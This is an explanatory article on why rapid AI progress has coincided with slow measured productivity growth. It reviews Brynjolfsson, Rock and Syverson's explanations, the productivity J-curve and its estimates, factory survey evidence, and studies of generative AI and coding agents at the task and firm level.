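# The modern productivity paradox: rapid AI progress and slow measured productivity growth

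## What was the paradox in 2017, and what could explain it?

The modern productivity paradox is that artificial intelligence (AI) has progressed rapidly while output per hour of work has grown slowly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) describes the paradox and examines four explanations for it. The paper first circulated in 2017, and its figures describe the economy and AI of that time. The explanation matters because growth in output per hour lets incomes rise without longer working weeks. In the United States, annual growth in output per hour had fallen by 1.5 percentage points. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that a drop of that size, if it lasted 25 years, would compound to a 45 percent difference in income per head.

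### Output per hour and what lies behind it

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. If output grows by 3 percent in a year and hours grow by 2 percent, labour productivity grows by about 1 percent. Output per hour can rise for several reasons, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency that compiles the US figures, separates them with an identity:

*growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of costs × growth in workforce skill)*

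The middle term is capital deepening. If capital accounts for a third of costs and capital per hour grows by 3 percent, capital deepening adds one percentage point to labour productivity growth. The last term covers shifts in the workforce towards more skilled and experienced people. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that remains after accounting for growth in measured labour and capital. Economists also call it the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, who set out the method in 1957. Because it is a residual, it includes the effects of new technology and better management along with any errors in measuring the other items. Measured TFP also falls in recessions, when firms keep staff and machines that they do not fully use, so economists often prefer utilization-adjusted TFP, which corrects for this.

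AI can raise productivity by either of the first two routes. A firm that buys servers and software has more capital per hour, and a firm that gets more from its existing inputs raises TFP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures below apply the identity to the United States, in percentage points a year. Small gaps in the sums come from rounding.

| Period | Labour productivity | TFP | Capital deepening | Workforce skill |
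|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Slower TFP growth explains 65 percent of the fall in labor productivity growth between the last two periods, and weaker capital deepening explains 34 percent. Changes in workforce skill did not contribute.

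### Solow's remark and the facts of 2017

Solow (1987) described an earlier version of this puzzle in *We'd Better Watch Out*, a July 1987 review in the *New York Times Book Review* of a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. The book announced a revolution in programmable automation, and Solow remarked that everyone who felt such a revolution was a little embarrassed, because productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote. Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

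It went away, at least in part, about eight years later. US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1994, then by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, as computers and the internet spread through business. From 2005 to 2016 it grew by only 1.3 percent a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar slowdowns in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, had compiled figures. Average growth across these countries fell from 2.3 to 1.1 percent a year. The financial crisis does not explain the slowdowns, since nearly all of them remain when 2008 and 2009 are left out. Official forecasters had begun to expect slow growth to last. In 2017 the US Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast of annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.5 percent.

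Meanwhile, technological progress seemed to be speeding up. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate of the best programs fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to 2.2 percent in 2017, compared with about 5 percent for people. The error rate on a standard speech recognition test fell from 8.5 to 5.5 percent in one year. These results impressed people at the time, though AI has since far surpassed them. Investors were also optimistic about technology. The technology-heavy NASDAQ share index more than doubled between 2012 and 2017, and yearly investment in private AI companies rose from $589 million in 2012 to over $5 billion in 2016.

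### False hopes

Perhaps the investors were wrong, as other optimists about technology have been. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. The economist Robert Gordon, the best-known pessimist about growth, sees a long decline in productivity growth. He treats the faster growth from 1995 to 2004 as a one-off and the slow growth since then as normal. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave another reason for pessimism when they found that in many fields a given amount of research yields less progress than it used to.

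Gordon's forecast leans on the recent past, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much the recent past is worth as a guide. They took US data from 1948 to 2016, averaged labour productivity growth over ten-year spans, and regressed each span's average on the average of the ten years before. The fitted line is:

*growth in one decade = 1.949 + 0.0857 × growth in the decade before*

An extra point of growth in one decade thus goes with less than a tenth of an extra point in the next. The R-squared, the share of the variation that the line explains, is 0.009. It is 0.023 for TFP and 0.030 for utilization-adjusted TFP. For growth of 1.3 percent, the line predicts about 2.1 percent in the following decade. That is close to the 2.2 percent a year for 2019 to 2025 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), but one accurate prediction is little evidence that the line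 is reliable.

The test is weaker than a sample of 50 would normally provide, because most of the observations overlap heavily. The ten years from 1950 and the ten years from 1951, for example, have nine years in common. Only six full decades fit between 1948 and 2016 without overlapping, which gives five pairs of consecutive decades. Grouping the data by decade to allow for this raises the standard error of the slope from 0.177 to 0.284. The range within two standard errors of the estimate then runs from about −0.5 to about 0.65. The data are therefore compatible with no carry-over between decades, and also with half of a slump persisting into the next decade. The regression removes an argument for pessimism, but it does not support optimism about AI, since it would predict a return to about 2 percent growth whether or not anyone had invented machine learning.

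A more direct reply to the claim that the computer boom was a one-off is Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison with the era of portable power, when electric motors and internal combustion engines were spreading. Productivity growth was slow for about 25 years, sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed again until 1932, and then averaged 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940. A technology can evidently raise productivity growth in more than one wave, but this is a single case, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say it does not guarantee that the pattern will repeat.

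To support their case, they calculated how much particular uses of AI could raise productivity. In 2016, about 3.5 million people drove vehicles for a living in US private industry. Suppose driverless vehicles let 1.5 million people do the same work. Private employment outside farming was 122 million, so 120 million people could produce what 122 million had. Labour productivity would be 1.7 percent higher (122/120 = 1.017). If the change took ten years, it would add 0.17 percentage points to annual productivity growth over that period.

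That is a large gain for one technology, but it would take about nine such technologies to make up the 1.5 points a year lost in the slowdown. The estimate also omits effects that could raise or lower the gain. The cars might be parked less of the time, which would save capital as well as labour. But the full gain would last only if the two million former drivers found work of about average productivity, and in the early years the industry would be hiring engineers faster than it was shedding drivers.

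The ten years are almost up, and the scenario is far from coming true. In 2017 the driverless-car company Waymo was covering 25,000 miles a week on real roads. Its cars now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week with nobody at the wheel. If a human driver gives roughly a hundred rides a week, which is a guess, that is the work of a few thousand drivers out of the two million. Waymo reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the service covers only a limited number of cities, and people still drive nearly all of the country's trucks, buses and taxis.

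### Mismeasurement

A second possibility is that productivity growth never really slowed and the statistics missed the gains. People spend hours a day on smartphones, social networks and downloaded media that cost them little or nothing, and gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods at the price that buyers pay. If a growing share of what people enjoy is free, measured output will lag behind actual output. Price indices can also make growth look slower than it is when they miss improvements in quality and so overstate inflation.

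In a 2017 paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Syverson asked whether uncounted gains from digital goods could be large enough to explain the productivity slowdown. On his preferred measure, productivity growth after 2004 ran 0.324 percentage points a quarter below its earlier pace. Over 43 quarters, this compounds to about 15 percent of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year by 2015, which is $8,400 for every American. To explain the whole slowdown, the uncounted benefits of digital goods would have to have grown by that much per person since 2004.

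Economists had already tried to value the internet by estimating consumer surplus, the amount people would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay. Most of the estimates, which Syverson updated, were between $17 billion and $132 billion a year. One method gave a much higher figure by counting the time people spend online as part of what they give up for the service and valuing that time at the wage. Using this method with generous assumptions at each step, including that people value all their free time at the average after-tax wage, Syverson still arrived at only $842 billion, less than a third of the missing sum.

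Syverson ran other tests of whether digital goods were hiding growth. If they were, the countries that use or make the most of them should have slowed the most. But the size of a country's slowdown is unrelated to the share of its households with broadband, and not clearly related to the share of digital industries in its economy. Within the United States, the industries that make and run digital technology would need to have raised their true labour productivity by 363 percent in 11 years to account for the missing output. Syverson also checked whether total income had outgrown total output, as it might if firms were paying workers to make things that they then gave away. It had, but the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and it came from profits while labour income shrank.

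Syverson regards none of these tests as decisive, but together they make it hard to believe that free goods explain most of the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that statistics have always missed some of the benefits of new products, so mismeasurement can only produce a slowdown if it got worse around 2004. However, these tests concern benefits to consumers that GDP leaves out. They provide little evidence about investment inside firms that GDP also leaves out, an error that matters for the explanation Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer.

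### Concentrated gains and wasteful rivalry

Another possible explanation is that the gains are real but go to a few firms, while others waste resources trying to capture them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI by 2017 were the targeting and pricing of online advertisements and automated trading in financial markets. Much of the profit in trading is another trader's loss. If both sides spend more on faster systems, the economy uses more engineers and computers but produces hardly any more output.

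Indirect evidence supports parts of this story. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal documented for the OECD in 2016 that the productivity gap between leading and average firms in the same industry had been growing. Profit margins had also diverged, and a small number of "superstar" firms were gaining market share.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that unequal gains still raise aggregate productivity. Labour productivity is total output divided by total hours, so an increase in output at one giant firm raises it as much as the same increase spread over thousands. Concentration can lower the total only if the leading firms hold back rivals or if competition for the gains destroys most of them, and nobody had shown waste on that scale. On Syverson's figures, wasteful rivalry could account for the whole slowdown only if the annual loss were nearly twice the value added of US digital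 industries, broadly defined, which was about $1.4 trillion in 2015. The widening gap between firms is better evidence of who was benefiting than of why growth slowed, and it is equally consistent with a technology that most firms had not yet learned to use.

### Implementation lags

The last explanation is that firms need many years to put a technology like AI to work. If so, the optimism about AI could be justified and productivity growth could still really have been slow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this the most convincing of the four explanations, and they see two sources of delay. An economy must accumulate enough of the new equipment to affect national totals. It must also make complementary investments in the processes, skills and organisation without which the equipment achieves little.

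Both delays should be longest for a general purpose technology, one that has uses across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The steam engine first pumped water out of coal mines, then drove factory machinery and trains, and the railways in turn needed standard time. The authors thought machine learning looked like a candidate because so much work involves perception or prediction. The label needs some care, because David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, complained that economists had applied it to so many inventions that history was hardly long enough to fit them all.

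Electricity is the best-documented case. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran down from them to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how the shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and how a breakdown could stop a whole floor. American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. For years, many of them just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft. They could do without the shafts only when every machine had a separate motor. Factories could then have a single storey and lighter walls, with machines arranged in the order of the work.

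This took decades. About half of US factories still had no electricity in 1919, some thirty years after the shift to modern alternating current began, partly because it did not pay to scrap a working plant designed around shafts. In the 1920s, cheap power from large utilities and good conditions for investment led manufacturers to build many new plants. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year for three decades, but David and Wright estimate that it grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. Growth surged in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which is consistent with a common cause.

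But the labor market changed too. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the combination of electrification and these labor market changes, so we cannot infer from it what electrification would have done alone.

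Computers followed a similar course. They took more than 25 years from the invention of the integrated circuit to reach their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent, and ten years earlier they had only half that share. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists among the common answers to Solow that computers were not everywhere in an economic sense. The second kind of delay occurs inside firms. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2003) compared changes in firms' computer spending with changes in their productivity over intervals of different lengths. The benefit was small over one year, grew as the interval lengthened, and peaked at about seven years. They attributed this to changes in business processes, and firms that install large planning systems do nearly always spend several times as much on redesign and training as on the hardware and software.

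Solow wrote his famous sentence in response to a passage in which Cohen and Zysman declined to show that automation had raised productivity, arguing that the effect would depend on how effectively firms used it. Solow called that a cop-out, but thirty years later much the same idea, now supported by evidence from factories and firms, was the leading explanation of the new paradox.

There is still some reason to doubt that AI's productivity gains are merely delayed. The comparison with steam, electricity and computers uses technologies that economists call general purpose because they eventually produced large gains, and it leaves out technologies that disappointed. The explanation also sets no date by which the gains should arrive, so another decade of slow growth would not disprove it. Delays in adopting AI can explain why it had not yet reversed the productivity slowdown, but they cannot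 have caused the slowdown, which began after 2004, years before machine learning's major advances. Syverson points to research by John Fernald and others that attributes the slowdown to the fading of earlier gains from making and using information technology.

The lag explanation has one measurable consequence. While firms are reorganising, they spend money and working hours on new processes, trained staff and data. National accounts record the hours but leave out much of the intangible capital those hours create, so a period of heavy preparation can look like a period of poor productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues called this pattern a J-curve, in which measured productivity growth first understates the true rate and later overstates it, when the intangible capital begins to yield ordinary output.

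## How can investment in a new technology first lower and later raise measured productivity?

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year, so its output is $10 million. It then takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around a new technology. Output falls to $9 million, hours worked stay the same, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But if the new way of working is worth the $1 million of goods those ten employees would have made, the firm's true output is still $10 million. The measured figure is lower because statisticians do not count a redesigned process as output, though they would have counted a machine the employees built for the firm.

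The next year, the ten employees return to production, and all 100 use the new process to produce $10.2 million worth of goods. Measured productivity rises by 13 percent. Hours and machines are unchanged, so a statistician must attribute the whole rise to TFP. Most of it comes from the ten employees' return to production, and the remaining $200,000 is the return on an asset the firm paid for a year earlier. With the asset counted, TFP did not change in either year.

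The pattern in which investment in a new technology first lowers and later raises measured productivity is called the productivity J-curve. Larry Summers suggested the name to Brynjolfsson and colleagues by analogy with trade, where a country's trade balance may worsen after a devaluation before it improves. They used driverless cars as an example, citing a Brookings Institution estimate that companies invested $80 billion in them from 2014 to 2017, when hardly anyone could ride in one. If all of that money paid for labour that created uncounted assets, the investment lowered measured growth in labour productivity by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

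### The formula and a toy economy

The 2017 paper expresses the error in measured TFP growth as the difference between two terms:

*measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (rK/Y) × g_K − (zI/Y) × g_I*

K is the stock of uncounted capital, I is new investment in it, and Y is measured output. r is the price of using a unit of that capital for a year, z is the price of a unit of new investment, and g is a growth rate. The K term is the uncounted capital's contribution to production, which statisticians mistake for efficiency. The I term is the output they miss while firms create that capital.

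Uncounted output and uncounted capital distort measured productivity growth only when their amounts change. A firm that spends the same amount on redesign every year, just enough to replace what wears out, has a constant amount of both, so its measured productivity growth is correct. Errors arise when investment surges or falls away, as it may when a general purpose technology arrives and then matures.

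Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate this with a toy economy in which measured output starts at 10,000 and grows by 5 percent a year. They set r at 0.12 and z at 0.3. In year 1, uncounted investment rises from 1 to 15 units, a growth rate of 14 (1,400 percent), and the stock of uncounted capital rises from 10 to 25, a growth rate of 1.5. The error is:

*(0.12 × 25 / 10,500) × 1.5 − (0.3 × 15 / 10,500) × 14 = 0.0004 − 0.0060 = −0.0056*

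Measured TFP growth is thus 0.56 percentage points too low. In year 3 the two terms cancel out. By year 6 investment has started to fall, from 250 to 220, but the stock is still growing, from 735 to 955:

*(0.12 × 955 / 13,401) × 0.30 − (0.3 × 220 / 13,401) × (−0.12) = 0.0026 + 0.0006 = 0.0032*

Measured growth is now about 0.3 points too high. The error disappears when investment stops in year 12, even though firms keep using the capital.

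However, the early dip is much too deep. All the uncounted investment in year 1 is worth 4.5 (0.3 × 15), or 0.04 percent of output, so leaving it out cannot lower measured output by half a percent. The formula is exact only for small changes. When investment grows fifteenfold in a year, multiplying its growth rate by its new share of output instead of its old share makes the result about fifteen times too large. The last column of the table corrects this by using the previous year's shares. Errors are in percentage points.

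| Year | Uncounted investment | Uncounted capital | Measured output | Error, current shares | Error, previous year's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 10,500 | −0.56 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 80 | 105 | 11,025 | −0.58 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 160 | 265 | 11,576 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 220 | 955 | 13,401 | +0.32 | +0.28 |
| 7 | 140 | 1,095 | 14,071 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| 9 | 50 | 1,245 | 15,513 | +0.09 | +0.14 |
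| 12 | 0 | 1,275 | 17,959 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

The J shape remains after the correction, but the dip becomes shallow compared with the later rise. The numbers are invented, so they show only that such a pattern is possible.

In the later phase, the extra goods are real and make people better off, but part of the apparent gain in efficiency is a return on earlier spending. The same would apply to the upswing that Brynjolfsson said in 2026 had begun.

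### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Applying the formula to a real economy requires an estimate of unrecorded investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, inferred it from stock market values. If investors value a firm at $3 million and its recorded assets would cost $2 million to replace, the other $1 million may be the value of assets missing from its accounts. Economists call the ratio of market value to replacement cost Tobin's q.

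The estimates changed as the paper developed, so it matters which version a figure comes from. In a revision dated January 2020, which has the same headline result as the published article, the authors used data on listed US companies from 1962 to 2017, with about 268,000 observations of one firm in one year. They fitted this equation:

*market value = constant + a × total assets + b × accumulated R&D*

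The estimate of a was almost exactly 1, so investors valued a dollar of ordinary assets at about a dollar. The estimate of b was between 2.2 and 2.8, depending on whether the comparison was across all firms, among firms in the same industry, or within each firm over time. Adding accumulated spending on sales and administration, another rough indicator of intangible capital, lowered the estimate of b to between 1.5 and 2.0. The paper calls b the intangible multiplier and interprets the part above one dollar as intangible capital and adjustment costs. On this interpretation, each dollar of R&D comes with roughly another dollar of unmeasured capital.

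They then correct TFP growth with a modified formula, which assumes that uncounted capital grows as fast as ordinary capital:

*true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of uncounted investment − growth of capital)*

The symbol η (eta) is uncounted investment as a share of true output. Suppose η is 5 percent, measured TFP grows by 0.4 percent, uncounted investment grows by 8 percent and capital grows by 2 percent. True TFP growth is then 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × (8 − 2), or 0.68 percent.

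The correction for R&D barely changes TFP. Companies have invested in R&D at a steady rate for decades, so the missing output and the missing input nearly cancel out, and adjusted TFP at the end of 2017 is only 1.6 percent below the official level. For computer hardware, adjusted TFP is 3.2 percent above the official level at the end of 2016. Hardware investment slowed after the dot-com crash, and since then the official figures have at times overstated growth, as expected in the later part of a J-curve. Software makes the largest difference, 12.4 percent, because investment in it has usually grown faster than other investment. Together, hardware and software account for the published result that adjusted TFP was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

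This result depends heavily on an assumed multiplier of 10 for both hardware and software, used because firm-level data on them were lacking. The assumption is based mainly on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital. The standard error was $4, so the range within two standard errors runs from $4 to $20. The correction is roughly proportional to the multiplier minus one, so a multiplier of 5 would give a little under half the correction, and a multiplier of 2 about a ninth.

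Share prices may also exaggerate intangible capital. The multiplier for R&D varied a great deal from year to year, though firms' skills and routines presumably change slowly. If investors overprice technology shares, the method counts the excess as capital. It also counts monopoly profits as capital, because the model assumes perfect competition. A firm with little competition can be worth far more than the cost of everything it has built. Well-run firms may also buy more computers and have higher share prices without one causing the other. On the other hand, the method misses any intangible capital unrelated to the assets firms record.

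### Why the adjustment deepens the slowdown

A 15.9 percent gap amounts to trillions of dollars of uncounted capital, but this missing capital does not explain the post-2004 slowdown. By the paper's own estimates, counting it makes the slowdown larger. In the first draft, from October 2018, the slowdown in TFP growth increases from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points a year once intangibles are included. The 2020 revision has smaller corrections but also finds a larger slowdown.

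| TFP measure | Growth 1995–2004 (% a year) | Growth 2005–17 (% a year) | Slowdown (points) | Level above official, end of 2004 | Level above official, end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Adjusted, 2018 draft | 2.53 | 0.85 | 1.68 | 15.9% | 22% |
| Adjusted, 2020 revision | 2.20 | 0.71 | 1.49 | 11.3% | 15.9% |

By coincidence, both versions include the figure 15.9 percent, but for different years. Syverson (2022) confirmed after publication, in slides for a talk also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, that the implied slowdown is larger than the official one.

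According to the 2020 revision, official figures understated TFP growth by 0.57 points a year before the slowdown and by 0.31 points after it, so the understatement does not explain the slowdown. The gap was widest in the late 1990s, when firms were investing heavily in software and the understatement from software alone reached about 1.25 points a year. It was close to zero in 2010 and had risen to 0.30 points by the end of 2016. To explain the whole slowdown, the average understatement after 2004 would have to be 1.80 points, nearly six times the estimate.

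A rising multiplier could narrow the difference. If each dollar of software came with much more retraining and redesign in 2015 than in 1998, the paper's constant multiplier would hide some of the recent growth. The paper acknowledges this but notes that a falling multiplier would make the slowdown even deeper.

These estimates do not explain Solow's original paradox either. The 2018 draft finds that the errors from hardware and software became noticeable only in the 1990s, after his remark. The largest understatement therefore came during the productivity boom and made the boom look smaller than it was. The J-curve could in principle produce a productivity paradox, but in these estimates it did not do so for computers. The broader lag explanation could still hold even if statisticians counted everything.

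### How much could AI have hidden by 2017?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated how much intangible investment in AI it would take to explain the weak growth of the 2010s. US GDP grew by 2.72 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 2.17 percent a year from 2010 to 2017. Applied to the 2017 GDP of $19.5 trillion, the difference of 0.55 percentage points is $107 billion. Companies' measured investment in AI in 2016 was between $26 billion and $39 billion. To account for the $107 billion, firms would have needed to make between $2.70 and $4.10 of uncounted investment for each dollar of measured investment (107/39 and 107/26). That is well below the corresponding figure for computers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call it "not implausible".

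Uncounted investment of $107 billion can explain only one year of slow growth. If uncounted investment rises from nothing to $107 billion, measured GDP growth is 0.55 percentage points too low that year. If it stays at $107 billion the next year, measured GDP is still too low, but its growth rate is correct. To lower measured growth by 0.55 points in each of seven years, uncounted investment would have had to rise by about $107 billion every year and reach some $750 billion, or 19 to 29 times the measured investment in AI. The authors doubted that AI explained much of the shortfall before 2017, because companies had been spending so little on it. In 2022 Syverson still thought that AI investment before 2020 had probably been too small to affect national figures.

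AI may also create capital that is especially hard to trace. When a firm uses its own data and models to build better models, it is using capital to produce more capital, and neither appears in the accounts. The 2020 revision notes that if firms mainly did this, standard productivity measures would lose their value.

### A direct look at American factories

Share prices give only indirect evidence of what happens inside firms. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the J-curve in data from factories. They helped the US Census Bureau design questions on AI for a mandatory 2021 survey of manufacturing plants, and linked the answers to records of output, employment and investment. They also used data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017 to compare each firm with itself over time.

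Most of the technology was older than today's chatbots. The survey asked whether plants used AI for any of six purposes, including quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they had technologies such as machine vision. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, that the survey covered about 28,500 plants and that 22.8 percent used any AI.

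The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower TFP, after allowing for size, other digital technology and many other characteristics. This comparison cannot rule out that struggling plants were more likely to try AI, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences whether a plant adopts AI but should not otherwise affect its productivity. The variable they chose was related to whether a lack of AI expertise had held the plant back. With this method, the estimated loss rose to about 44 percent.

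The researchers interpret this loss as the effect on marginal adopters, the plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise. It is too large to be typical of AI users. Even this interpretation needs caution, because plants that lack AI expertise may be more or less productive for other reasons. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, since the researchers found average losses across a range of methods.

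The later rise is harder to establish. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent over four years in which total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 percent. These figures cover only businesses that survived, so they exclude any that AI projects helped to ruin. The data also do not show when each firm adopted AI, so the researchers could not determine how long the losses last.

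McElheran and colleagues argue that much of the early loss is real. In the accounting model, output only seems to fall, because some of it takes the form of an asset that nobody counts. But the factories in their study that used AI showed signs of disruption. They built up more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs, and their profits fell at first. One likely cause is that an algorithm has to try new machine settings before it finds better ones, and spoils some output along the way.

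The losses were concentrated in older plants, where about half of the TFP loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well. Such practices include tracking problems on the factory floor and making sure that workers know their production targets. They are a form of intangible capital, so these plants were losing some of the asset that firms in the J-curve model build.

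One project can cause both kinds of loss. If a production line stands idle while engineers repair its software, the factory loses the goods the line would have made. If the engineers also work out a better procedure, they have created an asset. Better statistics could include that asset, but the goods would still be lost. A later upswing is also not guaranteed. The model assumes that firms' investments are worth what they cost, but a factory can disrupt its production and gain nothing.

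The loss at a plant may also overstate the loss to its parent company. In firms that used AI at only some of their plants, McElheran and colleagues estimate that labour productivity was 40 percent higher at the plants that did not use it, perhaps because lessons learned at one site were useful at the others. This estimate also relies on an instrumental variable, so its size is uncertain. But if those plants benefited at all, comparing individual plants will make AI look worse for the company than it was.

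## Why do large gains on single tasks become small gains for firms?

Most of the AI in the factory study predated ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Generative AI, which writes text and computer code, has since spread through offices. Studies often find gains of 15 percent or more on single tasks, but about nine in ten executives in a large survey saw no effect on their firm's productivity.

### Gains on single tasks

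In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't have it yet. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. With its help, they resolved 15 percent more problems per hour.

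The least experienced and least skilled workers gained about 30 percent in productivity. The best workers gained very little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI assistant had learned the best workers' habits and passed them on to the others. Some of the gain came from workers learning, because during software outages they still did better than before they had the assistant. But the study covered one firm, in a job where output is easy to count, and had no data on wages or on how many people the firm wanted to employ.

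The economist Alex Imas lists many other experiments, most with positive results, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review that covers research up to March 2026. One experiment tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with 758 management consultants. On tasks the model could handle, consultants who used it finished 25 percent faster and produced better work. On tasks beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, apparently because they trusted its wrong answers.

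*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025. They listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

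These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. They had a great deal of knowledge that the AI lacked. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

The tools have changed a lot since then. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Those ten took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers 4 percent less, though both uncertainty ranges include zero. METR (2026) considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that stood to gain most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks that they did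 not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

By 2026 many programmers were using AI agents, programs that edit files and run commands with little supervision. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied their spread at Microsoft. They used the records of colleagues who had not adopted the agents to estimate how much work early adopters would have done without them. The adopters completed 24 percent more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review) than estimated, with an uncertainty range of 14.5 to 33.7 percent, and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. Engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so adopters may have differed from the others. But when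 the researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date in 2025, they found no effect. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

Pull requests vary in how much work they contain, since an engineer can split one change into several. Extra code can also bring extra faults. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than output. Extra work for other engineers may therefore offset some of the time that one engineer saves.

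### What firms and workers report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected productivity over the past three years. The average estimated boost was 0.29 percent, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The executives expected a boost of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

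The survey answers are opinions, and the developers in METR's study badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work. An executive would also struggle to distinguish a 1 percent gain from the effects of other changes at the firm over three years. The survey is therefore weak evidence against small gains but better evidence against large ones, because few executives would overlook a 15 percent rise in output per hour across the firm.

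*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 US executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Measured by revenue, the gain in labour productivity from AI in 2025 was about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services, and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives perceived considerably larger gains. The researchers think the extra revenue may take time to arrive, but the executives may also be too optimistic.

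Revenue is an imperfect measure of the gains from AI. If AI cuts costs across an industry and competition forces prices down, customers receive the gain and revenue per worker may not rise. Revenue can also overstate the gain to the economy, because a sale that one firm takes from another adds little to national output. This matters here because the executives attributed their gains mainly to new products and better ways of reaching customers.

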